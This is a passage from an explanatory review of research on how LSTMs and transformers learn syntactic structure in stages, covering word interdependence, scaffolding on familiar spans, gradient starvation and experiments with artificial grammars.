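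Saphra and Lopez first applied the measure to a trained English model with one layer of 400 units. They compared it with syntactic distance, the number of steps between two words in the syntax tree. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one step from "questions" but four from "the". Interdependence generally fell as syntactic distance grew, even among pairs of words equally far apart in the sentence. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applied a related measure to two transformers, GPT-2 and BERT. It found that interactions weakened with distance in the text, but syntax affected the two models differently. These results come from trained models, so they can't show how the pattern developed.

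### Familiar and unfamiliar spans

The training experiment uses an artificial version of "either … or". The word "either" makes "or" likely later in the sentence, whatever comes between them. If the model already knows the phrase in between, such as "Socrates is mortal" in "either Socrates is mortal or not", it might build on that phrase to learn the connection between "either" and "or". If it learns the connection independently of the phrase, familiarity with the phrase should not matter.

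Saphra and Lopez generated a corpus of a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. They inserted 1,000 instances of a rule in which an opening symbol is followed by a span of $k$ ordinary symbols and then a closing symbol. In the familiar setting, they drew the spans from 100 fixed phrases and scattered 1,000 more copies of each phrase through the rest of the corpus. In the unfamiliar setting, the spans occurred only inside the rule. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 200 units on each corpus.

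| | Familiar spans | Unfamiliar spans |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Copies of each span outside the rule | 1,000 | None, except by chance |
| How often the closing symbol follows the span | About 1% of the time | Almost always |
| Learning the rule with spans from training | Faster | Slower |
| Applying the rule to new random spans | Fails | Works better |
| Interdependence of opening symbol and span | Higher, and rises during training | Lower |

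Familiar spans made the rule quicker to learn, but the model trained on them never learned to predict the closing symbol after a new random span.

The model trained on familiar spans had still learned something about the opening symbol. Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate that symbol's contribution, and found that this contribution predicted the closing symbol even after random spans, and did so earlier in training than in the model trained on unfamiliar spans. For spans of eight symbols, the model trained on unfamiliar spans gave the closing symbol a high probability based on the opening symbol alone. In the model trained on familiar spans, the probability rose substantially with each symbol of the span. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM uses familiar short sequences as scaffolding for longer ones.

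An earlier version from the same year, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), puts more emphasis on the downside. Its abstract presents the artificial data as illustrating that "high interdependence can hurt generalization". It also reports that, even on spans from training, the familiar setting reached a lower peak than the unfamiliar one and was "brittle to overtraining". The later version leaves out this comparison of peaks. Both versions suggest that the trade-off could explain why training language models on short sequences before long ones can speed up early progress but give worse final results.

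The failure to generalise may also come from the data. In the familiar corpus, the closing symbol always belongs at the end of a known phrase. A model that waits for a known phrase to end after an opening symbol would be right on every training example, but it would fail on random spans because they contain no such phrase. In the unfamiliar corpus, the model has to track the distance from the opening symbol instead. The first strategy builds on a known part, but because it works throughout the familiar corpus, an LSTM could learn it without any general preference for building on known parts.

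The two corpora differ in predictability as well as in the familiarity of the spans. With eight-symbol spans, the extra copies add 800,000 symbols, so most of the familiar corpus would consist of 100 phrases that the model can memorise. Repeating other phrases just as often in the unfamiliar corpus, but never using them inside the rule, would make the two corpora equally predictable.

### Frequency and gradient starvation

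Short patterns may come first because they are more frequent and consistent. English text contains many sequences like "the man", but "either" and "or" are rarer and the distance between them varies. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that their LSTM needed more examples to learn the rule across longer spans. Frequency could therefore explain much of the order in which an LSTM learns patterns from natural text, even if it doesn't build long patterns from short ones. But frequency can't explain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar spans, because the rule occurred 1,000 times in both settings.

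Another possibility is that learning short patterns hinders learning long ones. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. They analysed a classifier in which every example of a class has feature $x_1$ and a fraction $\lambda$ also has feature $x_2$. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class.

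As the network learns $x_1$, its error on these examples shrinks, and so does the gradient that would teach it $x_2$. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, then under some simplifying assumptions its probability for an input with only $x_2$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

Measured in log-odds, the network's confidence from $x_2$ alone is at most $\lambda$ times its confidence when training stops. If a tenth of the examples contain $x_2$ and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the network can be at most 72% confident from $x_2$ alone.

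Tachet des Combes and colleagues illustrated the effect by brightening photographs of dogs and darkening photographs of cats. A network trained on these images classified altered test images perfectly but was only 43.2% accurate on the originals, worse than guessing. It had learned to classify the images by brightness rather than by the animals' features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops a more general theory of the effect and proposes a training penalty to reduce it.

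Saphra and Lopez point out that familiar short patterns could slow the learning of longer ones through starvation. Their LSTM learned the long rule faster with familiar spans, which is evidence against a strong slowing effect. The failure on random spans looks more like starvation, since the model could reduce its training error by relying on known phrases, which left less error to drive learning of the general rule. But the opening symbol's own contribution also developed sooner in the familiar setting, so starvation did not completely block the general rule.

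Starvation is probably weaker in natural language modelling than in the photograph experiment. Brightness identified every animal in the photographs, so almost no error remained to drive the learning of other features. Local grammar leaves much uncertainty about the next word, so a language model can still reduce its loss by using topic. Starvation might therefore delay the learning of topic but would be unlikely to prevent it.

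Learning may also be faster because predictable spans interfere less with the training signal. Training sends errors backwards through the sequence, and an unpredictable span produces large errors of its own, which can obscure the signal that connects the closing symbol to the opening one. Saphra and Lopez measured smaller error gradients for predictable spans and accept that this could account for the difference in speed, so they rely on interdependence as evidence for building from parts. That measure shows that the finished connection depends on the span, but not that this dependence made learning faster.

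None of these experiments directly tests the order in which part of speech and topic are learned. Saphra writes in her thesis that "we don't present any causal evidence" that scaffolding explains this order. She says that a causal claim would require interfering with the scaffolding and using SVCCA to see whether the order changes.

### Artificial grammars

Artificial grammars let researchers change the structure of the data while keeping the model the same. Most recent experiments use small transformers, so they test whether models in general learn local structure first because of the data, not how LSTMs in particular behave.

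Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, report that models do not master the simple parts first. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each of which generates one kind of phrase within the full sentence. They prove that the model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum possible for that grammar, is a sum over the top-level subgrammars $A_i$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)_{A_i}$$

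Here $P$ is the true distribution of sentences and $Q$ is the model's. This equation holds throughout training, whichever term falls first, so it allows parallel learning but does not guarantee it. In experiments with transformers of up to four layers, the losses for all the subgrammars fell together.

Schulz and colleagues prove that a model will learn subgrammars in parallel if an update that improves one never makes the others worse. They believe that their models meet this condition because the models are large relative to the tiny grammars, but they did not check. They also leave RNNs and LSTMs to future work. Some of their grammars place unrelated subgrammars side by side, and there is little reason for a model to learn one of these before another. Their nested grammars are a better comparison with scaffolding.

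In two-layer transformers, training on a subgrammar before the full grammar could lower the final loss, but this benefit disappeared with four layers. After 20 epochs of such training, linear CKA between the attention layers of models with different random starts was 0.303 on sentences from the full grammar, compared with 0.249 without it. In the feed-forward layers, CKA was slightly lower with subgrammar training, at 0.511 compared with 0.535. Learning a subgrammar first can thus have a lasting effect on a model's representations, but the effect varies between layers.

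Other studies find clear stages. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token of sequences with a fixed tree structure, and found that the networks used progressively longer stretches of context. They propose that this happens because distant tokens are more weakly correlated with the last one, so a network needs more data to distinguish those correlations from chance. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found similar stages when the tree structure varied between sentences. The models first used the preceding one or two tokens and only later the wider context.

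Schulz and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Cagnetta and Wyart to differences in the task. Their grammars allow unlimited recursion, and their models predict every token instead of only the last. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, identify another factor that can produce either result. They generated four-token sequences from a two-level tree and trained transformers to predict the fourth token. The third token is the fourth's sibling in the tree and provides local context, while the first two provide wider context.

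Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta varied how many expansions each symbol commonly has. This number grows with the vocabulary size $V$ in dense grammars but stays small in sparse grammars, regardless of $V$.

| Grammar | Training time to use the sibling | Training time to use the full context | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Proportional to $V$ | Proportional to $V^3$ | Local first, then a plateau |
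| Sparse | Proportional to $\sqrt{V}$ | Proportional to $\sqrt{V}$ | Both together |

Doubling the vocabulary of a dense grammar therefore makes the first stage take twice as long and the second eight times as long. With 48 symbols, the plateau between the two stages lasted until training had run for roughly a thousand times as many steps. The sparse grammar had no plateau, even though its wider context was relatively more informative than the dense grammar's.

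This is the clearest causal evidence in the group, because the model and training settings stayed the same while the grammar changed. Hierarchical data evidently does not always lead a model to learn local structure first. This could also help explain the parallel learning that Schulz and colleagues observed, since most symbols in their hand-designed grammars have only a few expansions. Natural language seems closer to the dense case, where a category such as noun can become any of thousands of words, but the experiment does not measure where real text falls.

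Models may also learn partly in stages and partly in parallel. In Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a transformer learned the grammar levels closest to the words fastest, but those levels kept improving while it learned the deeper ones. Between epochs 5 and 30, the accuracy of recovering one level from the model's hidden states rose from 84.2% to 96.8%, while accuracy for the next deeper level rose from 57.2% to 87.5%.

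*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) examined 150 checkpoints of a transformer trained on an artificial grammar and found that the model learned the most abstract, global patterns first. This does not necessarily contradict the local-first order, because "global" there refers to broad categories of tokens, not to long stretches of text. A model could learn to separate nouns from verbs before it separates kinds of noun, and still learn to use nearby words before distant ones. The result also comes from two-dimensional plots of the token embeddings, which cannot show how the model uses context.

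*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) supports the frequency account for natural text. Word frequency, the probabilities of short word sequences and semantic similarity largely accounted for the models' predictions throughout training. Their influence changed in the same pattern in transformers, Mamba and RWKV, the last two of which, like LSTMs, carry a state from one token to the next. The study suggests that next-word prediction may be the main cause. This makes an explanation specific to LSTM gates less likely, although the study did not include an LSTM. It also considered sequences of at most five words, so it provides little evidence about when models begin to use the topic of a whole document.
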